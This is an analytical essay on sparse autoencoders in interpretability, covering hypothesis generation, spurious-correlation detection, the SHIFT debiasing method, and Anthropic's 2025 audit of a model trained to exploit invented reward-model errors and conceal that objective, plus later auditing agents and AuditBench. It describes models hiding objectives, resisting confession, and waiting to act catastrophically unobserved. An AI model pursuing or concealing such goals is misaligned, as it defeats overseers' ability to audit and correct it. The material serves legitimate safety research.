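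Peng and colleagues list further uses, one of which showed that the larger of two open models was better at archaic spellings such as "wood" for "would". Researchers have also used SAEs trained on models of proteins to form hypotheses about which structures make a protein stable at high temperatures. In economics, *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes testing large numbers of such hypotheses at once.

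### Supervised methods can discover too

Supervised methods can also discover unknown concepts, even though nobody can train a probe for a concept that hasn't been named. In hypothesis generation, the clicks and star ratings are labels, so one can train a network to predict them and then examine what its neurons respond to. NLParam works this way, as did the layer of 20 neurons that replaced the SAE in Movva and colleagues' experiment. Both found fewer significant hypotheses than the SAE, whose advantage was that its latents were easier to describe and overlapped less.

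Peng and colleagues added a definition of "unknown" in 2026 that allows the concept to be a familiar one. Someone could therefore search without an SAE by listing a thousand familiar concepts, having a language model label every text for each of them, and seeing which ones predict the outcome. This would be expensive, because labelling 114,000 speeches for a thousand concepts would take 114 million judgements. An SAE is cheaper because it gets a value for every latent from a single pass over each speech, but this advantage shrinks as language models get cheaper.

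SAEs are also not the only unsupervised option. *Discover-then-Name* (2024), which uses an SAE to find concepts in an image model before naming them, acknowledges that SAEs are "certainly not the only option for concept discovery". Movva and colleagues ran one test with known answers. They labelled a text as positive if it belonged to any of several topics, and each method had to identify those topics. On congressional bills, HypotheSAEs matched the five topics with an average F1 of 0.67, against 0.65 for BERTopic, but a language model judged BERTopic's wording closer to the true topics. HypotheSAEs had a clearer lead on Wikipedia articles, at 0.58 against 0.48.

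### Language models as rivals

The most serious competition now comes from language models that propose hypotheses themselves. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) compared HypotheSAEs with HypoGeniC and a new system, ExperiGen, on ten tasks with 16 test sets. GPT-4o predicted more accurately with HypoGeniC's hypotheses than with those from HypotheSAEs on 14 of the 16 test sets. HypotheSAEs did better only on congressional speeches, the largest dataset. GPT-4o with no hypotheses or examples also beat HypotheSAEs on 12 test sets.

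These accuracy figures are a poor measure of discovery. A model that can already spot fake reviews will score well without producing any new insight. Movva and colleagues had similarly complained that HypoGeniC's best hypotheses on Yelp, such as that the reviewer "expresses disappointment", mostly restated the task. Five of the ten tasks also had fewer than 1,000 examples, which is very few for training an SAE.

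ExperiGen is harder to dismiss. One AI agent proposes a hypothesis, and another writes code to test it and reports the results so the first can revise the hypothesis. Sengupta and colleagues found two to four times as many statistically significant hypotheses this way as with earlier methods. Five professors rated a sample of the hypotheses about what makes an argument persuasive, and they judged the hypothesis moderately or strongly novel in 88% of their 25 ratings.

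HypotheSAEs could not have discovered one of ExperiGen's findings. On a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, the first reply succeeded 19.9% of the time and later replies 9.5%. The order of replies isn't a property of any one text, so an SAE trained on the texts has no latent for it. SAEs can offer a very long list of concepts, but only concepts that the input contains and the SAE has learned to separate.

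It is less clear that language models are better than SAEs at proposing the initial hypotheses. Without the rounds of revision, ExperiGen found 7 significant hypotheses about headlines and 6 about fake reviews, compared with 18 and 16 for the full system. Much of its success therefore came from testing and revising. An agent could also test and revise hypotheses suggested by an SAE, but the comparison did not include such an agent.

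### What later checking catches

ExperiGen also gives the clearest example of a mistake that HypotheSAEs failed to catch. In the congressional speeches, HypotheSAEs found a highly significant association between the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" and Republican speakers. But this procedural phrase is used mainly by whichever party has the majority, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. When ExperiGen's agents tested the same hypothesis on sessions with a Democratic majority, the effect reversed.

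Held-out data from the same source could not have revealed this, because the held-out speeches had the same imbalance. Testing on such data catches patterns that arose by chance and descriptions that don't fit. To catch a confounder, which here was the majority party, someone has to think of it and find data in which it varies. Peng and colleagues are right that wrong suggestions can be caught, but those two steps are the hard part, and the SAE doesn't help with them. When data scientists reviewed the hypotheses that each method had accepted, they rejected 20 to 25% of those from earlier methods and under 5% of ExperiGen's.

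Researchers can build part of this check into the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes how HypotheSAEs selects latents so that the selection accounts for other variables. The researcher has to specify those variables, so this works only for confounders that somebody already suspects.

Checking the concepts an SAE suggests also can't reveal the ones it missed, and Squires and Ravikumar show that two different sets of concepts can explain the same data equally well. A social scientist can tolerate these gaps, but they are another reason not to treat a search that finds nothing as evidence that a model is safe.

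### Discoveries about texts and about models

Most of these successes reveal little about what happens inside a language model. HypotheSAEs analyses embeddings because they summarize text well, not to explain how the embedding model works. Jiang and colleagues say they are interpreting data. They use Llama, which they call the "reader", to study answers written by Grok-4 and GPT-5, whose activations they never saw. The results describe how those models behave, which is useful for safety work, but could not show that a model had a hidden reason for its behaviour.

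Peng and colleagues rely on two main successes. Only the second, Anthropic's work on how a model plans a rhyme, concerns a model's internals. That work used a relative of the SAE, and Peng and colleagues count such relatives as SAEs in their argument. The evidence that SAEs can discover unknown patterns in text is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can discover unknown parts of a model's reasoning, where Marks had expected interpretability to be most valuable.

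### Whether the distinction came after the results

The idea behind this distinction is older than the failures. Readers may still suspect that someone drew the distinction to protect the method, because all the failures fall on one side of it. But *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) had already contrasted SAEs with probing on these grounds, as Templeton and colleagues had a month earlier. Movva and colleagues submitted *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* on 5 February 2025, before Kantamneni and colleagues or DeepMind had published their probing results.

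Only after the negative results did defenders of SAEs explain them by distinguishing between discovering unknown concepts and working with known ones. Many researchers, including Bricken and colleagues and DeepMind's team, had earlier expected SAEs to help with known concepts too. Defenders who rely on the distinction therefore give up some of the original hopes, and they can't claim to have foreseen the failures.

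The distinction between known and unknown concepts also doesn't perfectly separate SAEs' successes from their failures. Jiang and colleagues tested how well SAEs find documents with a property that the user names, such as "model stuck in repetitive loop". Although the user supplies the concept, SAEs generally matched or beat ordinary embeddings across six datasets. In the loop example, the embeddings returned a document about repetitive loops, while the SAE returned one that contained a loop. Rakuten's detection of personal information is another success with a known concept. Having labelled examples, or a prompt that works just as well, may matter more than whether the concept is known. The user in the retrieval test could name the property but had no labelled examples of it.

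The position would be much weaker if language models, given the same texts and the same budget, regularly found everything that SAEs found. A good test would be to hide concepts of varying rarity in a large collection of texts, collect suggestions from an SAE and a language model, and check both sets in the same way, including for confounders. Movva and colleagues' test with known topics comes closest, but it used the most frequent topics in each collection, which are the easiest to find.

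## Finding spurious correlations and mislabelled data

A spurious correlation is a pattern in a dataset that predicts the labels only by accident, as question marks did in the first version of DeepMind's harmful-intent data. Finding one that nobody has noticed is a small example of discovering an unknown concept, and even the teams that reported the negative probing results found SAEs useful for it.

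### Reading the latents that separate two classes

The researcher first ranks latents by how much their average activity differs between the two classes, as for an SAE probe. The researcher then reads what each top latent responds to and judges whether it is relevant to the task, instead of fitting a classifier to these latents. In a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, the researcher would expect to find a latent for weapons near the top of the list, but not one for closing brackets.

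The ranking requires the task's own labels to define the two classes, but not labels for the flaw, so nobody has to mark which prompts end in a bracket. It can only reveal flaws that are more common in one class than in the other, though those are also the ones a classifier could exploit.

Smith and colleagues noticed the question marks because one of the best latents for separating harmless prompts from harmful ones seemed to respond to them. They also found differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets. They doubted they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data by hand.

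The SAE can come from a different model than the one that will use the data, because the flaw is in the text itself. Smith and colleagues suggested checking a dataset with a small open model that already has SAEs before training anything on a larger model.

Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the best single latent for each of their datasets and found several that seemed to have nothing to do with the task. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one latent had an AUC of 0.82 although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The probes used only the last token, so this difference alone could separate many of the texts. Another latent had an AUC of about 0.99 on three news datasets, apparently because it tracked the length of the text.

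The automatic descriptions were little help. The full-stop latent's description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", and the length latent's was about mathematical and programming notation. The best latent for a dataset about Italy, with an AUC of 0.99, apparently fired on Italian things, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone relying on the descriptions would have been right to suspect the first two latents but would have looked for the wrong flaw, and would have suspected the Italian one wrongly. It is safer to read the texts that activate a latent and then check the dataset.

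### The grammar latent

Kantamneni and colleagues also used a latent to find labelling errors in CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, with an AUC of 0.76. It also fired on some sentences labelled "grammatical", and many of those labels looked wrong, such as those for "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco."

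To estimate how many labels were wrong, the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 random sentences and took the majority vote. The vote differed from the label for 25% of the sentences. In a similar, earlier check by CoLA's creators, native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

Some of the extra disagreement probably comes from the models' mistakes. One of the latent's five strongest disagreements with the labels is over a sentence that ends "and seduce Ishtar he did". The models' vote also marked it as ungrammatical, but the inversion is ordinary, if slightly literary, English. The latent and the models may both be reacting to unusual phrasing as well as to bad grammar.

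The researchers used the vote as ground truth to score three classifiers trained on the original labels: logistic regression on the raw activations, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and the single latent. All three were about 75% accurate, roughly the same as the original labels. But on the sentences whose labels the vote had overturned, the single latent did best, followed by the SAE probe, with logistic regression well behind.

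That looks like a win for SAEs, but some arithmetic makes it less impressive. Let $m$ be a classifier's accuracy on the disputed quarter of the sentences and $r$ its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

$$A = 0.25\,m + 0.75\,r$$

If two classifiers have the same $A$, the one that leads by 20 points on the disputed quarter must trail by nearly 7 points on the other three quarters. There are only two possible labels, so agreeing with the vote on a disputed sentence means disagreeing with its CoLA label. The original labels therefore score zero on these sentences, while random guessing would score 50%. A classifier can score higher on them just by following its training labels less closely.

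For someone cleaning a dataset, it matters more how often a classifier is right when it contradicts a label. As shares of all sentences, it contradicts $0.25\,m$ of the labels rightly and $0.75\,(1-r)$ wrongly. If its overall accuracy is 75%, the two are equal:

$$0.25\,m + 0.75\,r = 0.75 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 0.25\,m = 0.75\,(1-r)$$

A classifier that is exactly as accurate as the original labels is right in half of its disagreements with them. Suppose, for illustration, that $m$, the share of wrong labels a classifier catches, is 0.5 for the latent and 0.3 for logistic regression. Out of 1,000 sentences, the latent flags 250 and is right on 125 of them, while logistic regression flags 150 and is right on 75. Half of the sentences each one flags are mislabelled, compared with a quarter of sentences picked at random. The latent finds more errors but raises more false alarms in the same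 proportion, and moving its threshold could make logistic regression flag more sentences too. A fair comparison would let both flag the same number.

### What an ordinary probe finds

After finding these flaws with SAEs, Kantamneni and colleagues checked whether logistic regression could have found them too. For CoLA, they listed the sentences labelled grammatical that the classifier most confidently called ungrammatical. The top five include the tobacco sentence and "Susan hopes herself to sleep", and they look like clearer errors than the latent's top five. For the AI texts, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that the tokens with the highest average scores were mostly punctuation. People interpret latents in the same way, using the latent's direction instead of the probe's. Smith and colleagues accepted that logistic regression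 would plausibly have exposed the flaws in their own data, given more time.

Kantamneni and colleagues nevertheless gave two reasons why SAEs might still be better than probes for finding spurious correlations and mislabelled data. The practical reason is that the tools already exist. Neuronpedia lets anyone look up the texts that activate a latent in a public SAE, whereas each new probe has to be run over a large corpus. Looking up a latent saves some work, but running a probe over a few million tokens takes little compute.

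The other reason is that a probe has a single direction, which blends everything that helps to predict the label. Suppose question marks and closing brackets are both more common in harmless prompts, and a question mark adds 3 to a probe's score while a bracket adds 1. The highest-scoring texts will be full of question marks, so the researcher may not notice the brackets until they fix the question marks and train another probe. An SAE with a latent for each would put both on the list at once. The two case studies don't test this advantage, because each involved only one flaw.

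The probe also had an advantage because the researchers already knew what was wrong when they looked at its results. A list of punctuation marks is easier to interpret for someone who knows that the last character matters. Counting the last characters in each class would have exposed that flaw too, but only if someone had thought to do it. A better test of both points would be to plant several flaws in clean datasets and give analysts either an SAE or a probe.

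### Removing a cue without data that isolates it

Marks wasn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering spurious correlations. His stronger claim was that someone who already knows about a spurious cue can use interpretability to remove it, even without labelled data that isolates it. Data isolates a cue if it includes cases where either the cue or the intended concept appears without the other, such as male nurses in a dataset where the other nurses are women. With enough such cases, one can retrain the classifier instead, so the claim matters only where they are missing.

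His main evidence is SHIFT, a method that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested in *Sparse Feature Circuits* on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier mostly learned gender. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, it predicted gender with 87% accuracy on a balanced test set and profession with only 62%.

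SHIFT first estimates how much each latent matters to the classifier. If $m$ is the classifier's loss on a biography and $a$ is the latent's activity, switching the latent off changes the loss by approximately

$$m(a=0)-m(a)\;\approx\;-a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all latents, so the researchers don't have to switch off each latent in turn. For more accuracy, they averaged the gradient over several values of $a$. A person then inspects the most influential latents, decides which are irrelevant to the task, and sets those to zero. The researchers can then retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents switched off.

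In Pythia, 67 latents passed the threshold for influence, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. In Gemma-2-2B, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. They used no biographies of male nurses or female professors until the final test. In the results below, "worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: worst group |
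|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. The retrained classifier's accuracy at predicting gender stayed close to chance, even though latents often miss cases of their concept and so might have left enough information about gender for it to relearn. Switching off the same number of random latents had almost no effect. Switching off neurons instead of latents worked much less well, even when the researchers used the balanced data to choose the neurons.

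The concept bottleneck in the table also needs no isolating data, and it doesn't use an SAE. It gives the classifier only a list of how strongly each text resembles various concepts. On Gemma, it came closer to the balanced classifier than SHIFT did before retraining, but not closer than SHIFT did after retraining.

### Deleting the gendered words

A much simpler method also worked on the same task. Hua (2025), in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biased training data and trained an ordinary probe on what was left. On Pythia-70M, this probe was 93.7% accurate on the balanced test and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining.

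That probe used layer 1 of the model, while SHIFT's classifier used layer 4. The deletion method reached only 86.5% at layer 4. Someone without balanced data might not have known which layer to choose, so the tie with SHIFT slightly overstates how well deletion works. But Hua also got 92.7% using only another model's token embeddings, before any processing by the model, so the task hardly requires a language model.

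Hua also found that SHIFT had relied heavily on individual words. Ten of the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues had removed from Pythia came from an SAE on the embeddings. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group. Removing the other 45 gave 84% overall but 58.5% on the worst group.

Hua concluded that Bias in Bios is too easy a test, not that SHIFT is a bad method. Marks agreed in a reply to Hua's post. He thought the experiment still showed that SHIFT does what its designers intended. But he did not accept that SHIFT would obviously keep working where deletion fails, because SHIFT might have succeeded here only by doing the equivalent of deletion. He called the evidence that it would work more generally "very weak". SHIFT does keep one advantage, which he considered minor. It can expose a cue that nobody has noticed, whereas deletion requires knowing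 the cue in advance.

Elsewhere, Marks said that the result did not undermine the conceptual argument that interpretability could solve this kind of problem "despite almost no other technique having a chance". The quoted claim was wrong for Bias in Bios, because deleting words also needs no labelled examples that isolate gender, only a known cue and a list of words. The argument could still hold for cues that no word list captures, but the experiment meant to support it doesn't involve such a cue.

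Marks suggested comparing SHIFT with deletion on a dataset of Amazon reviews, where the two concepts are a review's sentiment and the type of product. These are harder to separate by deleting a few words. Karvonen and colleagues had used the dataset in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), which automated SHIFT in order to compare SAEs with one another. One version uses a language model to pick the irrelevant latents, as a person would. The other picks them with a probe trained to detect the spurious cue, which requires the labels that SHIFT was meant to do without. This second version can measure how cleanly an SAE separates two concepts, but it cannot test Marks's claim.

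Bias in Bios was still in use in 2026, when *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* used it to compare SHIFT with a faster way of finding influential latents. The paper does not list word deletion among its baselines.

### Whether the data is ever unobtainable

Methods for removing a cue without isolating data are rarely needed if people can nearly always collect that data. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* (2025), Marks largely accepted this objection for ordinary failures. He argued that standard training will usually beat interpretability when a bad behaviour is easy to elicit and detect, and advised people outside research to try getting better data first. He then gave examples where there are obstacles to these approaches.

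A classifier trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays may learn to recognise the hospital instead if all the X-rays with pneumonia come from one hospital and all the others from another. Fixing the data might mean moving sick patients between hospitals, which would be expensive and unpleasant but possible.

The other examples include two problems that more work on datasets would not solve. In one, which Marks had raised in defending SAEs, a model predicts what people will believe instead of estimating the truth, and nobody can label the answers that matter. In the other, a model behaves well until it is certain that it could get away with a catastrophic action. Developers can build fake opportunities, but the model may be waiting for evidence that is nearly impossible to fake. It isn't known how often real models will have either problem.

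SHIFT is also likely to struggle on such cases. In April 2024, Marks wrote in *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* that he expected the step where a person judges the latents to "completely fail" for a model that might be reporting human beliefs. A latent for "true" and a latent for "true according to smart humans" would be active on the same statements wherever people can check the answer. Where people can't check, they can't tell which latent represents truth. Telling the two latents apart would therefore be as hard as telling a model that reports the truth from one that reports human beliefs.

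He saw two ways forward. Researchers could interpret latents by their connections to other latents instead of by the texts that activate them, or they could look for problems where latents are easier to judge. A commenter gave an example of the second approach. If a latent for the questioner's intelligence affected which answer the model gave, not just the wording, that would be a warning sign even if nobody knew the right answer.

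Another commenter questioned whether SHIFT had worked without data that separates gender from profession. The researchers had interpreted the latents using texts from the Pile, which presumably mentions plenty of male nurses and female professors. Marks replied that the biased biographies alone would probably have been enough, because a latent that fires on "she" and "her" is recognisable from biographies of female nurses. The latent might fire on female pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but he thought that hypothesis was crazy. He conceded that such alternatives could be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behaviour.

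In either case, the person judging the latents already knew that pronouns indicate gender and not profession. They used that knowledge in place of labels, and could have used it to write a list of words to delete. SHIFT has a real advantage only if people can recognise an unwanted concept when they see its latent but can't remove it from the text or label it in the data.

Hua proposed testing SHIFT closer to that situation, by using it to improve a deception probe in the setting where Apollo Research had found linear probes better than SAE probes. Marks pointed to a related method that changes what a model learns from its training data without changing the data. Models trained to write insecure code can become misaligned much more generally, and he reported that the method made them up to ten times less misaligned while they still learned to write insecure code. This is much closer to a safety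 problem than sorting biographies. But the misalignment shows up in the models' answers to ordinary questions, and by Marks's own rule, standard training should be hard to beat when a problem is that easy to observe.

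## The 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective

Interpretability should compete better with simpler methods when a model's answers look acceptable but the reason for them is hidden. In March 2025 a group at Anthropic led by Sam Marks and Johannes Treutlein published a test of this kind. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams of researchers, who knew nothing about the training, to find out what was wrong. The fastest team used SAEs and finished in 90 minutes. Defenders of SAEs cite this success more than any other.

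### Fifty-two invented errors

Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings. People can't rate millions of answers, so a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot is trained to get high scores from it. The predictions contain errors, and a chatbot can get high scores by exploiting them.

The researchers made up 52 such errors. Reward models supposedly like chocolate in any recipe, even an omelette. They supposedly also like country populations in brackets, needless decimal places ("July has 31.0 days") and unrequested film recommendations. As Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* explains, the training then had three parts:

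- The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time, on synthetic blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that described the errors as real. This taught the model about the errors but did not make it exploit them.
- They trained it to exploit 47 of the 52. It then began to exploit the other five as well, and even new errors that it read about only during testing.
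- They trained it not to admit any of this, because by default it readily explained that it wanted a high score.

The five held-out errors are the evidence that the model had an objective and not just 47 bad habits, because those habits would not explain why it picked up the other five. The only connection between chocolate and decimal places is that, according to the documents, reward models score both highly. The researchers called the objective "reward model sycophancy", meaning doing whatever the model expects reward models to score highly, even when the scores are mistaken.

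### Four teams

The teams began with an open-ended investigation. The organisers then gave them one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. To win, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and produce the list.

| Team | Could use SAEs | Had training data | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
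| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | More than 70 | No |

Team 4 had no access to the model's weights either, so it could only send prompts and read the answers.

All three winning teams succeeded by finding the synthetic documents, which made up a very small part of the training data the teams had received. Once a team had found them, it could easily finish the audit by reading the list of errors in the documents or asking the model what it knew about errors in reward models.

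The auditors also learned much from the model's answers alone. They catalogued its odd habits and had it rate itself on various traits (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). In response to some prompts designed to get around its secrecy training, the model mentioned avoiding the subject of reward models. A team can use clues like these to decide what to look for in the data.

### How one latent led to the documents

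One researcher found the documents for Team 1. The teams knew only that they were looking for concerning behaviour, so the researcher gave the model a sentence describing an AI assistant with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which latents were active. The training texts that most strongly activated one of these latents were synthetic documents about errors in reward models.

The sentence mentioned neither reward models nor any of the 52 behaviours, so the connection seemed to have come from the model itself, and the SAE seemed to have exposed something the model had learned to conceal. Anthropic described the researchers as initially "astonished". If the method worked in general, an auditor could prompt a model to process text about its own motives and look through the active latents for anything suspicious.

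However, the objective was stated in the documents that activated the latent, not in the latent itself, and the auditor could read those documents only because they were in the data available to the SAE's users. In a different collection of texts, the same latent's strongest examples might have been ordinary articles about machine learning, which would have been a much weaker clue.

### The semantic-search baseline

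The researchers later found a simpler explanation for the success. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended, so a method that only compares the meanings of texts might connect them too.

Semantic search is such a method. An embedding model turns the query $q$ and every document $d$ into vectors, $e(q)$ and $e(d)$, and the search ranks the documents by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the query's:

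$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{e(q)\cdot e(d)}{\lVert e(q)\rVert\,\lVert e(d)\rVert}$$

The researchers computed the embeddings with a small outside model and used Team 1's sentence as the query. One of the revealing documents ranked 20th, so an auditor reading down the list would have reached it quickly, without training an SAE or running the audited model.

The success of semantic search weakens the case for SAEs in two ways. First, a tool that needs much less compute could have done the same job. Second, the SAE latent may have responded to a similarity between the sentence and the documents that was available from the texts alone, since semantic search found the connection without using the model. Experiments on random networks had raised the same concern about latents in general, that they may describe the text and not the model.

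The baseline benefits from hindsight, because the researchers already knew that the answer was in the training data and that this query had worked with an SAE. But Team 1's researcher had thought of the query without knowing the answer, and searching the data with it would have been a natural next step. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, later wrote in a comment on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) that searching the data with embeddings "obviously helps a ton" with this model.

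### Where latents worked and search did not

The researchers nevertheless denied that SAEs were only doing "fancy semantic search". They looked for cases where the query had no obvious connection to the documents, and found two.

One demonstration of the behaviour was an omelette recipe in which the model included chocolate. An auditor who wants to know why the chocolate is there could use the recipe as a search query, but this turns up other recipes, which don't explain it. When the researchers looked at the latents that were active while the model wrote the recipe, they found latents for errors in reward models among those for food and cooking. An omelette recipe has nothing to do with reward models, so this connection is much more likely to come from the model than from the text.

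The other was the token that opens the assistant's turn. This token is the same whatever the user has asked, so a search engine can't use it to find relevant text. One latent for errors in reward models was active on 96% of these tokens, as one would expect if the model had learned to associate the errors with its role as an assistant, and not only with recipes or films.

A sceptic could still object that the latent represents AI assistants in general. The synthetic documents discuss AI assistants at length, so they might have activated it most strongly for that reason alone. Reading the texts that activate a latent can't rule this out, but changing the latent and observing the effect can help.

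Anthropic reported that switching such latents on and off showed them to be "causally responsible" for the model's mentions of chocolate. A more detailed study of the same model, in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, complicates that claim. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how the model answered "Chocolate" when asked to name, in one word, the best ingredient to put in a soup. Units for errors in reward models promoted this answer only weakly, both directly and through units for baking ingredients. Units unrelated to reward models, such as those for herbs and aromatics, promoted it more strongly. Training had apparently given the model a habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food came up, alongside its more general objective.

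Suppressing the reward-model units still changed the answer to "vegetables". Both findings can be true if the habit and the objective each favor "chocolate". Suppose "chocolate" scores 10, with 8 points from the habit and 2 from the objective, and "vegetables" scores 9. Removing the objective's 2 points lowers "chocolate" to 8 and changes the answer, even though the habit contributed more. An auditor who stopped after the suppression experiment would be right that the objective mattered but could easily overestimate how much.

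Chocolate is also a poor test of whether the model has an objective or a habit, because it was one of the 47 errors the model was trained to exploit. The five held-out errors are a better test, because the model was not directly trained to exploit them and so had less opportunity to form a separate habit for each.

The same study confirmed that the reward-model units were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, and that units for the conversation format fed directly into them. The researchers had not expected this, and suggested that auditors could look for other traits by inspecting whatever is always active when a model plays the assistant. For defenders of SAEs this may be the most useful result, because it requires neither a suspicious sentence nor an example of bad behaviour. But nobody tested it blind. As with the omelette result, the researchers found it when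 they already knew the objective and could recognise the relevant latents.

### What four teams can show

The times in the table are weak evidence about whether SAEs speed up an audit, because only three teams had training data. If SAEs made no difference and each of these teams was equally likely to finish first, a team with SAEs would still have come first two times out of three. The two SAE teams averaged about 16 researcher-hours, and the team without SAEs took 10.

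The teams also differed in size, which affects the count of researcher-hours. If six people work separately for an hour and one finds the answer, the team has used six researcher-hours, while a lone researcher with the same luck would have used one. Team 1's figure of 1.5 hours reflects a good idea one person had early on, as well as the tool that person was using.

Team 4's failure shows that the objective was not obvious from the model's answers. It doesn't show what SAEs contribute, because the team lacked both the weights and the training data, and Team 3 won without SAEs. Anthropic concluded that access to the data had been crucial, which is plausible because every winning team found the documents. A team with the weights but no data would have been a better test. A reader who had applied to join Team 4 also doubted that its members were as skilled as professional jailbreakers at extracting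 secrets from models.

The biggest limitation is that the documents explicitly described what the model was exploiting, and the three winning teams had copies. A real model might acquire a bad objective from millions of small influences during training, with no document that describes it. Semantic search would find nothing in that case. SAEs would lose part of their advantage, because people in this game recognised the important latents by the documents that activated them.

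The documents may also have made the latents easier to find. The SAEs in the game had been trained on data that included the documents, so they had plenty of text from which to learn a latent for errors in reward models. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found a relevant latent with an SAE that had not been trained on the documents, but they did not test whether the latent would have helped an auditor.

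The model's knowledge of its objective was unusually easy to elicit. When the researchers gave it an empty prompt, 2.4% of the texts it wrote revealed information about the invented errors. In the discussion below Anthropic's post, one of the researchers called this an artefact of the training and estimated that the rate would have been about zero if the documents had been mixed into the model's original training data. The same artefact may also have helped the teams that questioned the model, so it doesn't clearly favour SAEs over other methods.

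Repeating the game with better controls is difficult because people who have played it know the answer. Building a new model also takes a lot of work. Marks estimated that this one had taken the equivalent of 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work, though he thought he could make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months. He was replying to Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, who worried that models built for such tests might not resemble the cases he feared most. Greenblatt argued that current models are bad at concealing information, so questioning them works better than it would on the more capable systems he had in mind.

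### Replaying the game with AI agents

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported on an AI agent that played the game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent could start the investigation many times without remembering the answer, and it found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypotheses, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

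The researchers described both interpretability tools and semantic search as key to winning. This is better evidence for interpretability than the time Team 1 took, because it draws on many attempts. It also suggests that the two kinds of tool were useful together, whereas the earlier comparison had treated search as a replacement for SAEs. But the researchers had developed the agent on this same game, so its results may not carry over to others. The revealing documents were also available for the agent to find. The agent sometimes struggled in ways that a person would not, such as losing track during a long investigation. *AuditBench*, a later benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours, let researchers compare tools on more than one case.

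The agents' success rates also show how little an unsuccessful audit proves. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit would find it with probability $p$ and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-p)}{0.1\,(1-p)+0.9}$$

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and an audit has probability $p$ of finding one that exists. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden objective falls only to 8.8% with $p = 0.13$, and to about 6% with $p = 0.42$. These figures assume that a real objective would be as easy to find as one that the training data spells out.

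The researchers who traced the model's answer about soup made a similar point about their own method in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They wrote that they might "get lucky" and catch some problems but would very probably miss important ones. They thought a search that found no problems should make people only slightly more confident that a model was safe.

Anthropic, which ran the original game, was equally careful about its claims. It advised against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance and said that the work "doesn't tell us if interpretability provides value for alignment audits in practice". It claimed only that, in some cases where semantic search fails, SAEs can find suspicious training data and connect it to a model's behaviour. The examples of the omelette and the assistant's opening token support that claim, and they are better evidence for SAEs than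 the 90-minute win, which semantic search could have matched.

<!-- Note for the editor: the researcher flagged that the fetch tool had refused the audit paper (S2) as "not to be used" under any address, and left the decision to you. I saw no decision, so I did not draw on S2. The researcher-hours, team access, the rank of 20 and the 96% figure come from your brief; the rest comes from the other pages. If S2 is cleared, the section can add each team's detailed route and the search tests. -->

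## Later audits and rival tools

The 2025 audit covered a single model, and every winning team could read documents that described the model's objective. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate each one many times without access to the training data. By then SAEs also had new competitors that describe activations in ordinary sentences.

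### Fifty-six models and one agent

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught half of the models their behaviour through example conversations and the other half through documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

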